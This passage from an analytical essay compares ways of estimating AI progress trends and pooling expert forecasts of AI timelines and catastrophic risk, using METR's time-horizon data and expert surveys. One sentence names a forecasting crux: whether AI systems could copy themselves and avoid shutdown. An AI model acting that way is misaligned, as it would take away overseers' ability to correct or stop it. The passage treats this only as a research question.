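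| July 2025 | Varies | Nine benchmarks | 2.5 to 17 months | – |
| January 2026 | From 2019 | Original 170 | 196 days | 162 to 223 days |
| January 2026 | From 2023 | Original 170 | 165 days | 129 to 211 days |
| January 2026 | From 2023 | Revised 228 | 131 days | 107 to 161 days |
| January 2026 | From 2024 | Original 170 | 109 days | – |
| January 2026 | From 2024 | Revised 228 | 89 days | – |
| November 2026 | Recent models | New, harder tasks | 3.6 months (110 days) | – |

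The January estimates of the doubling time range from 89 to 196 days, and their intervals account for only part of that spread. On the original tasks, starting the trend in 2024 instead of 2019 cuts the doubling time by almost half. Switching to the revised tasks cuts it by another fifth. METR attributed this second reduction to changes in the estimates at both ends of the trend. On the revised tasks, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%.

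Errors in the human task times seem to matter less for the trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in those times through the whole calculation, and every variation changed the doubling time by less than 10%. The horizons, however, rose by 28% to 47% when the analysis accounted for people's failed attempts. ErnestScribbler did not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals, which would make the recorded times for those tasks too short and could change the doubling time.

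The November figure of 3.6 months (about 110 days), from Kinniment and colleagues, is longer than January's 89 days. The tasks changed again between the two, so the difference doesn't show a slowdown.

### A small check on pooling

Three of METR's results were public by mid-2025: the long-term doubling time of about 7 months, the possible recent doubling time of 4 months, and the nine-benchmark comparison. Pooling them shows what an analyst might have concluded then, which we can compare with the November 2026 figure.

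Only the long trend has a usable margin of error, which gives a standard error of 9.4% on the logarithmic scale. The calculation below uses an assumed standard error of 20% for the 4-month trend, which rests on little more than a year of models. The nine benchmarks range from 2.5 to 17 months, with a midpoint of 6.5 months on the logarithmic scale. Nine values drawn from a normal distribution span about three standard deviations on average, so this range suggests a standard deviation of 0.65 on that scale. Dividing by √9 gives a standard error of about 22% for their mean.

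| Method | Centre (months) | 95% interval | Contains 3.6 months? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse-variance weighting | 6.2 | 5.3 to 7.3 | No |
| DerSimonian–Laird | 5.8 | 4.2 to 7.9 | No |
| Hartung–Knapp | 5.8 | 2.8 to 11.8 | Yes |
| Prediction interval (k − 1 degrees of freedom) | 5.8 | 1.7 to 19 | Yes |

An analyst who relied on the plain interval would have expected time horizons to grow five- to eightfold over the next 16 months. A doubling time of 3.6 months implies about 22-fold growth over that period. Adding between-source variance widened the interval, but it reached 3.6 months only after the Hartung–Knapp correction for having three sources. METR's informal range of one to four doublings a year, or a doubling time of 3 to 12 months, was nearly the same as the Hartung–Knapp interval.

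This result depends on the assumed 20%. With any value from 10% to 30%, the plain interval misses but the Hartung–Knapp interval does not. With 40%, the three sources no longer disagree by more than their stated errors, so τ² falls to zero, and the Hartung–Knapp interval shrinks to 4.7–9.2 months and misses too. The prediction interval also depends heavily on the degrees of freedom, and with the usual k − 2 it would run from five days to 17 years.

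One outcome can't establish how often a method's intervals contain the truth, and anyone who runs this check now already knows the answer. The calculation also doesn't account for the tasks and models that two of the three sources share. The 3.6-month figure describes later models on other tasks, so it isn't the true value that the earlier sources were estimating. If progress sped up, 7 months may have been right for 2019 to 2025. The plain interval would then have been a fair summary of the past but a bad forecast, because using it as a forecast assumes that the trend stays the same.

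### The shape of the curve

A forecast needs an assumption about the shape of the curve as well as an estimate of its slope. On a logarithmic chart, a steady exponential is a straight line. The trend might instead have switched to a steeper line in 2024, or it might be faster than exponential, with each doubling taking less time than the one before.

The three possibilities soon diverge. The next table starts from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 5.3 hours in November 2025 and projects it two years ahead. In the third curve, which is invented, the first doubling takes 131 days and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

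| Curve | Doublings in two years | Growth | Horizon in working months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady since 2019 (196 days) | 3.7 | 13 times | 0.4 |
| Break in 2024 (89 days) | 8.2 | 295 times | 9.4 |
| Faster than exponential | 7.7 | 213 times | 6.8 |

The statistical interval around the 196-day trend allows growth of 10 to 23 times, so the choice of curve matters far more than the stated margin of error. The third curve overtakes the second about 11 weeks after the two-year period ends. Its doubling times add up to 1,310 days, so it predicts an infinite horizon after 3.6 years. Nobody should take that literally, but it shows how sensitive such a curve is to small changes in its parameters.

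According to a reanalysis of METR's results up to GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, the data can't show which curve the trend follows. The analyst used a method from educational testing that gives each task its own difficulty, which is related to how long the task takes a human but not determined by it. The analyst then fitted four curves for ability over time: a straight line, two that bend upwards and one that levels off. All four matched the past data equally well, with an average squared error of 0.067, but their forecasts differed greatly. The curve that levels off almost never reached tasks that take a human one working month, while the other three eventually did.

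A METR researcher replied that the record goes back to 2019 and that some of these curves would probably fit the early years badly. The researcher guessed that a straight line and a slightly upward-bending curve would do best. When the analyst added the older models, the four curves became even harder to tell apart by their fit, although the record had a visible kink that no single smooth curve could follow. The analyst didn't fit a line with a break, so this comparison doesn't rule one out.

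Ho and colleagues fitted a break to the trend on their benchmark scale. The best fit put it in April 2024, with slopes of 0.35 units a year before and 0.69 after, both outside the interval of 0.45 to 0.67 that they give for a single trend. The later slope was 1.95 times the earlier one, just short of the doubling that their detection method uses as its threshold. When they ran the method on simulated data with no acceleration, it raised a false alarm 38% of the time. A break found this way is therefore weak evidence of acceleration unless other measures show one too.

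An apparent acceleration may also come from the unit of measurement. Nguyen and Fithian estimated from the data how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes a person. Difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes and rose steadily elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. On METR's revised tasks, GPT-4 had a horizon of under 4 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, had one of an hour. Models moved through the easier range during the period when the trend seemed to steepen, so some of the apparent break in 2024 may reflect the scale. The continued fast growth beyond 30 minutes is harder to explain this way.

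Combining different trends can also produce an acceleration. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* uses revenue as a separate measure. The combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic 10-fold. As Anthropic's share of the total increases, the total grows faster even if neither company's growth rate rises.

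### Averaging over curves

Instead of choosing one curve, an analyst can give each a weight and average their forecasts. The Bayesian rule for the weights is:

weight of a curve = prior weight × L / (sum of prior weight × L over all the curves)

L is the probability that the curve assigned to the data before anyone saw them, and the prior weight is how plausible the analyst found the curve beforehand. When one curve predicted the data much better than the others, L mostly determines the final weights. When all the curves predicted the data about equally well, L roughly cancels out and the final weights stay close to the prior weights.

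In the two-year example, the steady curve stays well below one working month and the other two far exceed it. The averaged probability of reaching one-month tasks is therefore almost exactly the combined weight of the two faster curves, which is 67% if all three have equal weight. An analyst who gave the steady curve a weight of 60% would get a probability of 40%, and one who gave it 10% would get 90%. If the curves fit the past equally well, no one can tell from the data which analyst is right.

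Averaging the curves' probabilities preserves the differences between their forecasts. The variance of the combined forecast is the average of the curves' own variances plus the variance among their central forecasts. If each curve has a standard error of half a doubling, its own variance is 0.25. With equal weights, the central forecasts of 3.7, 8.2 and 7.7 doublings have a variance of 4.0. The total standard deviation is about 2.1 doublings, or a factor of four in either direction, and almost all of it comes from not knowing which curve is right. An analyst who averaged the doubling times first and then drew one curve would leave out this part of the uncertainty.

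People often do the weighting informally. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast the best time horizon at the end of the year. The long-run trend implied slightly under 20 hours, but she raised her median to 24 hours because recent progress might have been faster (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra, 2026). The post-2023 trend, with a doubling time of 131 days, would have implied about 45 hours, so on a logarithmic scale her adjustment gave the faster trend roughly a quarter of the weight. By early March, METR had measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a margin of 5.3 to 66 hours, and Cotra considered her forecast much too conservative.

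More elaborate averages also depend on judgement. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecasters at the AI Futures Project (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) combined six ways of predicting when AI could replace a company's human AI researchers. One extrapolated employees' estimates of how much AI sped up their work, and gave mid-2028. Another extrapolated the share of research tasks that Anthropic had automated, and gave late 2027. Their own simulation, restricted to runs that matched METR's new estimate of AI's effect on Anthropic's progress, gave a median of February 2027. All the forecasters concluded that 2027 was likely.

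The six results are less independent than they look, because several rely on METR's assessment of Anthropic or on Anthropic's own figures. The same group's record also shows that averaging curves doesn't correct the error when all of them are too slow. Less than three months earlier, even in the fastest version of their model, the probability of an AI-driven speed-up as large as the one they now inferred was below 4%.

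### How fast Anthropic is improving its models

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published in November 2026, combined more kinds of evidence than any of the trends above. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the work. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they also reviewed employee surveys and results for unreleased models, but they didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems.

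The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's common benchmark scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared growth since October 2025 with the rate before. Different parts of the analysis gave different ranges:

| Basis | Progress compared with the earlier rate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| AECI, Anthropic's models | 1.9 times | 1.5 to 2.8 (95% interval) |
| AECI, other reasonable analyses | – | 1.1 to 2.9 |
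| AECI, models from all developers | 1.4 times | – |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times | 1.3 to 3 |

METR offered two explanations for the gap between 1.9 and 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the growth since, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. In both cases, a single index would be comparing models whose scores don't reflect capability in the same way. Mowshowitz notes that adding newer, unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, and that the public models alone fit a single jump followed by the old pace.

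METR's staff arrived at the overall range of 1.3 to 3 by weighing the evidence, not by using a formula. They settled on about 2 and said that a figure nearer to 1.3 or 3 would not surprise them. They didn't say how probable it is that the true figure lies within the range, so the chance that it is below 1.5 is unclear. That chance is about 10% if the range is a 95% interval on a logarithmic scale, and about 20% if it is an 80% interval. METR also guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and called that judgement substantially uncertain.

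The surveys are the weakest of the known evidence. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had concluded that a staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because people are poorly calibrated on such questions. Cotra tried to check the surveys another way. Progress depends on computing power as well as research labour, so she reasoned that doubling the overall pace would require AI to make researchers about ten times as productive. Staff reported a roughly twelvefold increase. The agreement is encouraging, but her calculation assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally, and she says that substantially more or less than ten is plausible.

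A single number without a range had already caused confusion. In August, Anthropic's public risk report said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in that version and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

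Because of the redactions, readers can't check how METR weighted the hidden evidence in its November estimate or how much of that evidence overlaps with AECI. According to METR, Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could help other developers. That reason doesn't imply that the hidden evidence favors a higher or lower estimate. The public analyses of AECI go as low as 1.1, whereas METR's range starts at 1.3. The redacted evidence may have justified the higher floor, but readers can't check whether it did.

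## Combining forecasts and risk estimates from people

The evidence about when AI will automate all human work, or whether it will cause a catastrophe, consists mostly of people's beliefs, usually stated as probabilities, because no test or trend line shows either directly. Analysts can combine these beliefs in several ways, and for one widely quoted pair of AI risk estimates, the choice of method changes the result by a factor of six.

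### Rules for pooling

The most common rule is the linear pool, a weighted average of the forecasters' probabilities:

linear pool = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

Here pᵢ is forecaster i's probability and the weights wᵢ add up to 1. The logarithmic pool multiplies probabilities instead of adding them. The analyst gives each outcome a score of p₁^w₁ × p₂^w₂ × …, then rescales the scores to add up to 100%. For a yes-or-no question, this is the same as taking the weighted geometric mean of the odds, p / (1 − p). With two equally weighted forecasters, that mean is the square root of the product of their odds.

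In an example from *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), one expert gives three outcomes probabilities of 60%, 36% and 4%, and another gives them 75%, 5% and 20%. The linear pool is 67.5%, 20.5% and 12%. The logarithmic pool is 75%, 15% and 10%, because the low estimates of 5% and 4% reduce the pooled probabilities of the second and third outcomes more than they do in the linear pool.

The arithmetic mean and the geometric mean of odds differ most when someone gives a very low probability. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) compares a pair of forecasts of 1% and 10% with a pair of 0.1% and 10%. The arithmetic mean hardly changes, from 5.5% to 5.05%, while the geometric mean of odds falls from 3.2% to 1.0%. The geometric mean's larger drop is better only if the forecaster who said 0.1% had good reason to go that low and wasn't just overconfident.

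An analyst can average forecasts of dates in two ways. The first is to average the experts' probabilities that the milestone will have happened by each year, which is the linear pool again. The second, quantile averaging, is to average the dates the experts give for each probability, so the pooled 10% date is the average of their 10% dates. Taylor and Meng (2023), in *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions*, call these vertical and horizontal averaging, after their directions on a chart of probability against year. Taking the median instead of the average gives the same result in both directions.

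### Two experts 15 years apart

Suppose one expert expects a milestone in 2030 and another expects it in 2045, each with a bell-shaped distribution and a standard deviation of 2 years.

| Method | Centre | Standard deviation (years) | 95% interval | Probability each expert gives that interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying the distributions | 2037.5 | 1.4 | 2034.7 to 2040.3 | 1% |
| Quantile averaging | 2037.5 | 2.0 | 2033.6 to 2041.4 | 4% |
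| Linear pool | 2037.5 | 7.8 | 2026.7 to 2048.3 | 95% |

Multiplying the experts' distributions applies inverse-variance weighting to whole curves, so disagreement between the experts doesn't widen the combined distribution. The combined interval covers years that both experts consider very unlikely.

Quantile averaging keeps the standard deviation at 2 years, and so does the logarithmic pool when the two curves are equally wide. *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* (Cooke, 2022) proves that the spread of a quantile average never depends on how far apart the experts' forecasts are. If the second expert had said 2145, the standard deviation would still be 2 years.

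In the linear pool, as in an average over trend curves, the disagreement adds to the variance, which becomes 4 + 7.5² = 60.25, for a standard deviation of 7.8 years. The pooled curve peaks at 2030 and 2045 and assigns only 0.6% probability to the years from 2035 to 2040. Its mean of 2037.5 is therefore a poor summary, and an analyst should report both peaks.

The case for the linear pool here is that at least one expert must be badly wrong. Whatever year the milestone arrives, it will be at least 7.5 years from one of the two forecasts, which is almost four of that expert's standard deviations. A well-calibrated forecaster should miss by that much about twice in 10,000 forecasts. The linear pool allows for either expert being wrong, whereas the other methods produce a compromise date that neither expert thinks is likely.

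Cooke tested the methods on 49 studies in which experts had answered questions from their own fields whose true answers were known. He checked whether each pooled forecast's ranges contained the true values about as often as they should. A statistical test at the 5% level rejected the quantile average in 28 studies and the equally weighted linear pool in only two. Most of the individual experts were overconfident too, and the same test rejected about three-quarters of them. This helps to explain why the linear pool, which widens the result, did so well.

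Results from other fields are mixed. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013), in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, proved that the quantile average always has the lower variance, and they found support for quantile averaging in forecasts of American economic growth and inflation. Taylor and Meng list three studies of electricity prices, two in which the linear pool (averaging probabilities) was more accurate and one in which quantile averaging was, and a study of wave heights in which the two were about equal. They propose averaging at an angle between vertical (probabilities) and horizontal (quantiles), using the angle that would have worked best on past forecasts, so their method requires a record of those forecasts.

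### When the linear pool is too cautious

The linear pool can also err in the opposite direction, by being underconfident. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011) proved in *Combining Predictive Distributions* that this happens whenever every forecaster is calibrated, their forecasts differ, and the pool gives weight to all of them. The pool's 95% intervals then contain the truth more than 95% of the time, so they are wider than they need to be.

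A simulation in the paper shows why. Three forecasters predict the sum of four facts and some noise. Each forecaster knows one fact that they all share and another that only she knows, and allows correctly for what she doesn't know. The standard deviations of their forecasts range from 1.73 to 1.79. Together they know almost everything, so a good combination should be more certain than any of them. The linear pool's standard deviation is 1.94, larger than all three, because it counts disagreement that comes from their private knowledge as extra uncertainty. The pool still predicts better than the best single forecaster, but a sharpened version, with a standard deviation of 1.57, predicts better still.

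Gneiting and Ranjan sharpen the pool with a beta transform:

sharpened probability = B(w₁F₁ + w₂F₂ + …)

Fᵢ is forecaster i's probability that the quantity will be below some value, and B is the cumulative beta distribution, a curve from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two parameters, α and β. If both are 1, the formula gives the ordinary linear pool. If both are 2, it turns a pooled 90% into 97% and a pooled 10% into 3%. Setting the parameters requires past forecasts with known outcomes. Gneiting and Ranjan set them using 500 days of temperature forecasts for Seattle, and the adjusted pool predicted later temperatures better than the linear pool did. For daily returns on American shares, the improvement was negligible.

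Pushing pooled probabilities towards 0 or 1 in this way is called extremising. For yes-or-no questions, the usual formula raises the odds to a power:

extremised odds = (pooled odds)^a, with a greater than 1

The right value of a depends on how much evidence the forecasters share, which is the same unknown as the correlation between sources. Suppose two forecasters start at 50%, each sees a different piece of evidence, and each arrives at 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, someone who had seen both would multiply the odds and get 16 to 1, or 94%. Averaging gives 80%, so a should be 2. If they had instead both read the same report, 80% would already be correct and a should be 1.

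Extremising can also push in the wrong direction. If two forecasters start from a base rate of 10% and each sees independent evidence that raises their estimate to 20%, the combined evidence implies 36%. Squaring the pooled odds instead gives 6%, which is below the base rate even though the evidence raised both estimates. The formula moves probabilities away from 50%, which is right only if the base rate was 50%. This matters for estimates of catastrophic risk, which are nearly always below 50% and for which people disagree about the base rate.

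Sharpening a pooled forecast is justified when the forecasters have been well calibrated in the past, hold different evidence and have answered enough similar questions to show how much to sharpen. Gneiting and Ranjan themselves consider the linear pool a reasonable choice when experts are overconfident or past data are scarce. Both conditions hold for long-range AI forecasts, and many of the forecasters rely on the same few trends, so the linear pool is the better default and there is little basis for sharpening.

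### Weighting experts by their test results

The linear pool still needs weights. Roger Cooke's method, known as the classical model or structured expert judgment, sets them by examination. Before the questions of interest, each expert answers perhaps ten to 20 seed questions from the same field, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know. For each one, the expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile. In one exercise for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the experts had to estimate how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. (The answer was 200.)

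An expert's weight is the product of two scores, statistical accuracy and informativeness. If an expert is perfectly calibrated, 5% of the correct answers should fall below the expert's 5th percentile, 45% between the 5th percentile and the median, and so on. Statistical accuracy is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would deviate from this pattern at least as much as the actual expert did. Informativeness measures how concentrated the expert's distributions are compared with a wide background range. Experts whose accuracy score is below a cutoff get no weight.

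Cooke's method, like inverse-variance weighting, rewards narrow ranges, but only in experts whose ranges have proved reliable. Suppose expert A's 90% ranges miss two of ten answers, one above the range and one below, and expert B's miss six, three above and three below. If the other answers split evenly around each expert's median, A's accuracy score is 0.83 and B's is 0.002. Even if B's ranges are half as wide as A's, which gives B roughly twice A's informativeness score, B gets less than half a percent of the weight. Inverse-variance weighting would give B four times as much weight as A.

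Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, compared Cooke's weights with equal weights in 49 studies with 530 experts. They set the weights using 80% of the seed questions in each study, scored both pools on the rest, and repeated this for every way of dividing the questions. Cooke's weights had the higher combined score in 42 of the 49 studies. The advantage came from narrower distributions, since the average accuracy score was a little lower for Cooke's weights, at 0.43 against 0.54 for equal weights.

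Scoring on separate questions avoids one weakness of earlier tests. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that in an older comparison, which Cooke's method won in 44 of 45 cases, the researchers scored the method on the same questions that set the weights, using its own formula. The newer comparison still uses that formula. The distance between the pooled median and the truth is a more neutral measure. By this measure, averaging the experts' medians gave errors 65% larger than Cooke's method did and 46% larger than the equally weighted linear pool did, so the equally weighted pool's errors were only about 13% larger than Cooke's. Most of the improvement over averaging medians came from asking experts for full distributions and pooling those, which requires no seed questions. In the salmonella example, the average of the experts' medians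 was 533, while the medians of both pools were close to 200.

The weights can also be unstable. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, seven experts had all of the weight under some divisions of the questions and none under others. In *Palliative Non-Operative Management in Geriatric Hip Fracture Patients*, two of nine participants, both surgical residents, received 93% of the weight based on 14 questions. Critics cited in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) argue that ten questions are too few to tell whether an expert is calibrated, and that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgments.

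Cooke and colleagues tested whether the differences between experts might be due to luck. In each of 49 studies, they shuffled the answers at random among the panel's members 1,000 times and rescored the panel each time. If experts differed only by chance, the real panel's average accuracy should have been above the 95th percentile of the shuffled panels in two or three studies, but it was in 20. Many panels therefore have real differences in skill, though Cooke and colleagues estimate that in about a fifth of panels the experts may be equally good or equally bad.

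The method's advantage also varies with the application. The World Health Organization used it to estimate how much disease comes from different foods. According to *Attribution of global foodborne disease to specific foods*, Cooke's weights had a better combined score than equal weights in 62% of cases, but equal weights were slightly more accurate. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) tested the method with language models as the experts. It found the method most useful when some of the models were unreliable, and simple averages competitive when all were strong.

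For AI timelines, an analyst could write seed questions about benchmark scores or company revenue that will resolve within months. The answers would show which experts give ranges that are too narrow. It is much less certain that people who do well on these questions also know more about events decades away. Cooke and colleagues also warn against treating a questionnaire sent to many experts as structured judgment, and the best-known evidence on AI timelines is such a questionnaire.

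### The AI Impacts survey of researchers

The research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023 about when machines would reach various milestones. The 2023 round produced medians of 2047 for all tasks and 2116 for all occupations. Adamczewski reanalysed that round to see how much the results depend on choices made after the answers were collected.

Half of the respondents gave the probability that a milestone would be reached within fixed periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years. The other half gave the number of years until the probability reached 10%, 50% and 90%. The two versions of the question should produce the same curve but did not. For machines that outperform people at every task, the median answer among respondents asked for years was a 50% chance within 20 years. Among those asked for probabilities, the median was 30% at 20 years and reached 50% only at 40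 years.

Asking about tasks rather than occupations is also a difference in wording. In one question, respondents estimated when machines would accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In the other, respondents estimated when machines could be built to do so for every occupation. The instructions for both were to consider feasibility, not adoption. An occupation consists of tasks, so the answers should be nearly the same, yet the published medians are 69 years apart. The gap roughly measures an error that no respondent reported, since people with a settled view of the date would not change it by decades when the question changed by a few words.

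To combine the answers, the survey's authors fitted a smooth curve to each respondent's three points and averaged the curves' probabilities. Some of the fits were poor. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve had 99.98%. But when Adamczewski used curves that passed through all three points, the combined result hardly moved. The choice of pooling rule mattered more, and the data ruled out several options:

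- Averaging the years fails because a few respondents gave enormous numbers. The mean answer for a 50% chance of automating all occupations was about 784,000 years, and the median answer was 70.
- The geometric mean of odds fails because many respondents gave probabilities of exactly 0% or 100%. One forecast of 0% makes the whole pool 0%, whatever everyone else says.
- Capping extreme answers avoids this, but the cap then largely determines the result. The ordinary average of probabilities was roughly equivalent to a geometric mean with every answer capped at odds of ten to one.

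Experts' single-number forecasts may typically have enormous errors. *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* (Cooke, 2026) finds that these errors appear to follow a distribution with very fat tails. It uses simulated data to show that averages from such distributions may not stabilize as the group of forecasters grows.

Adamczewski merged the two wordings with equal weight and used the median. He has little confidence that the median is better than the mean and chose it mainly because it gives the same result for years and for probabilities.

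| Question and method | 20% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks, mean of probabilities | 2031 | 2110 |
| All occupations, mean of probabilities | 2051 | 2843 |
| Both wordings merged, median | 2048 | 2103 |

The linear pool gives the year 2843 because respondents are divided. For the years around 2080 to 2100, many gave the automation of all occupations a probability near zero and many others gave it one near 100%. As long as more than a fifth of respondents stay close to zero, the mean can't reach 80%. The median doesn't depend on how far away the minority is, so it produces a more confident forecast. The merged result has 55 years between its 20% and 80% dates, a shorter span than either question gave by itself, even though merging added the disagreement between the two questions.

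The spread of answers shows how much respondents disagree, which the median leaves out. The median respondent gave full automation a 20% chance by 2048, but the middle half of respondents gave answers from 1% to 60%. For 2103, the middle half gave answers from 25% to 100%. Adamczewski found that a band containing 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the entire chart.

Earlier charts of the survey also showed a 95% interval, but it was narrow because it measured how precisely the survey had estimated the average answer among all researchers of this kind. Suppose 1,000 researchers give probabilities with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. The standard error of their average is 30 / √1000, or just under 1 point, so the interval extends less than 2 points either way. With 100,000 researchers, it would shrink to about a fifth of a point either way, although nobody would know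 any more about when automation will arrive. A forecast interval has to come from the pooled distribution, whose central 60% here runs from 2048 to 2103.

Adamczewski also checked 20 publications that cited the survey's 2023 results. Seven reported a date for full automation. Six of those seven gave only the result for tasks, which is the earlier one, and none gave only the result for occupations. He takes this as a reason to publish one merged figure, since readers will otherwise pick whichever they prefer. A merged range shown with the spread of answers would be a reasonable compromise, because a merged median year would hide both the effect of wording and the disagreement among respondents.

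### Forecasts of catastrophe

Pooling is harder still for events that have never happened. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022 to produce careful estimates of such risks. The 169 participants were either domain experts, who had studied AI, nuclear war, pandemics or other threats, or superforecasters, who had done exceptionally well in earlier tournaments on short-term questions. They made forecasts, wrote out their reasons and tried to persuade each other.

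Nobody can collect a prize for predicting human extinction correctly, so the organisers rewarded other things, such as persuasive arguments, accurate short-term forecasts and correct predictions of what other participants would say. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* gives the definitions. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a population below 5,000. The medians were:

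| Event by 2100 | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.4% |

The superforecasters and the experts disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. The institute reported in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* that few people changed their minds. Disagreement about when human-level AI will arrive explains only part of the gap on AI. In a follow-up survey, the median superforecaster's estimate of the probability of extinction from AI rose from 0.38% to 1% on the assumption that such AI would exist by 2070. That is still below the experts' estimate without that assumption.

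Both columns call for caution. About half of the experts who signed up dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may be unusual. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning, and felt the discussion was spread too thinly over dozens of questions. The tournament also took place before ChatGPT was released.

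Wording may matter even more for tiny probabilities than for dates. When the institute's researchers asked members of the public about extinction, answers given as odds ("1 in …") were about a million times lower than answers given as percentages. One of the institute's staff thought superforecasters and experts would be less affected, because they are used to probabilities or had thought about the subject before. That is plausible, but even an effect a thousand times weaker would exceed the gap between the two groups' estimates.

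The published 95% intervals around these medians have the same limitation as those in the AI Impacts survey. They estimate the median answer in a larger sample of participants. They don't include any forecaster's own uncertainty, and they can't include an error of judgement the whole group shares.

The tournament's results so far give an analyst no grounds for favoring the group that has forecast more accurately, or for weighting risk estimates by short-run accuracy, as Cooke's method would. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares each participant's accuracy on those questions with their estimates of long-term risk. It reports correlations close to zero for every risk, none of them statistically significant. The test is weak, however, because 38 questions give a noisy measure of individual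 skill, which would hide a modest link.

The extinction forecasts themselves will hardly ever help us tell which forecasters are more accurate. If humanity survives to 2100, a forecaster who put the risk of extinction at 0.4% will have given survival a probability of 99.6%, and one who put it at 3% will have given survival 97%. The ratio of those probabilities is 1.03, so eighty years of survival would barely favour the lower estimate.

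### 20% and 0.12%

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes a more intensive format that the Forecasting Research Institute tried in April and May 2023. The institute recruited 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, and had them work together for eight weeks. The concerned group were domain experts referred by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and by others in the effective altruism movement. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant.

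A concerned group and a sceptical group estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover for at least a million years. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Several people who lowered their estimates attributed the change to events outside the study, such as policymakers' new attention to AI. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

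The groups also searched for questions that would settle part of their disagreement by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI systems could copy themselves and avoid being shut down, but the answer should close only about 5% of the gap. The groups agreed that powerful AI was likely, both giving it a probability of around 90% by 2100. But the concerned group started from the observation that more intelligent species have often driven others to extinction, while the sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly.

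A single estimate from the two medians depends on the rule:

arithmetic mean: (20% + 0.12%) / 2 = 10%

geometric mean of odds: √(0.25 × 0.0012) = 0.0173, or a probability of 1.7%

The median of all 22 participants' estimates would be no help. If the groups' estimates don't overlap, the median lies in the gap between them, and adding one participant to either group would move it into that group's range.

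Which mean is correct depends on why the groups disagree. If exactly one group has the right view of the world, and each is equally likely to be right, the rules of probability give a 10% chance of catastrophe. If both groups are instead estimating the same figure with random errors in log-odds, the best estimate is 1.7%. The interviews and follow-up surveys fit the first explanation much better, because the groups differ in their basic assumptions and months of discussion didn't bring them together.

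The geometric mean is also sensitive to differences between very small probabilities. If the sceptics had said 0.012% instead of 0.12%, the arithmetic mean would have stayed at 10%, but the geometric mean would have fallen to 0.5%. The experiment with odds and percentages gives reason to doubt that forecasters can tell a risk of 1 in 800 from one of 1 in 8,000.

Both averages depend on the mix of participants. With three sceptics for every concerned participant, the arithmetic mean would be 5% instead of 10%, and the geometric mean of odds would be 0.45% instead of 1.7%. The organisers chose equal groups to study the disagreement, not because they considered the two views equally likely.

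### Whether to publish a single number

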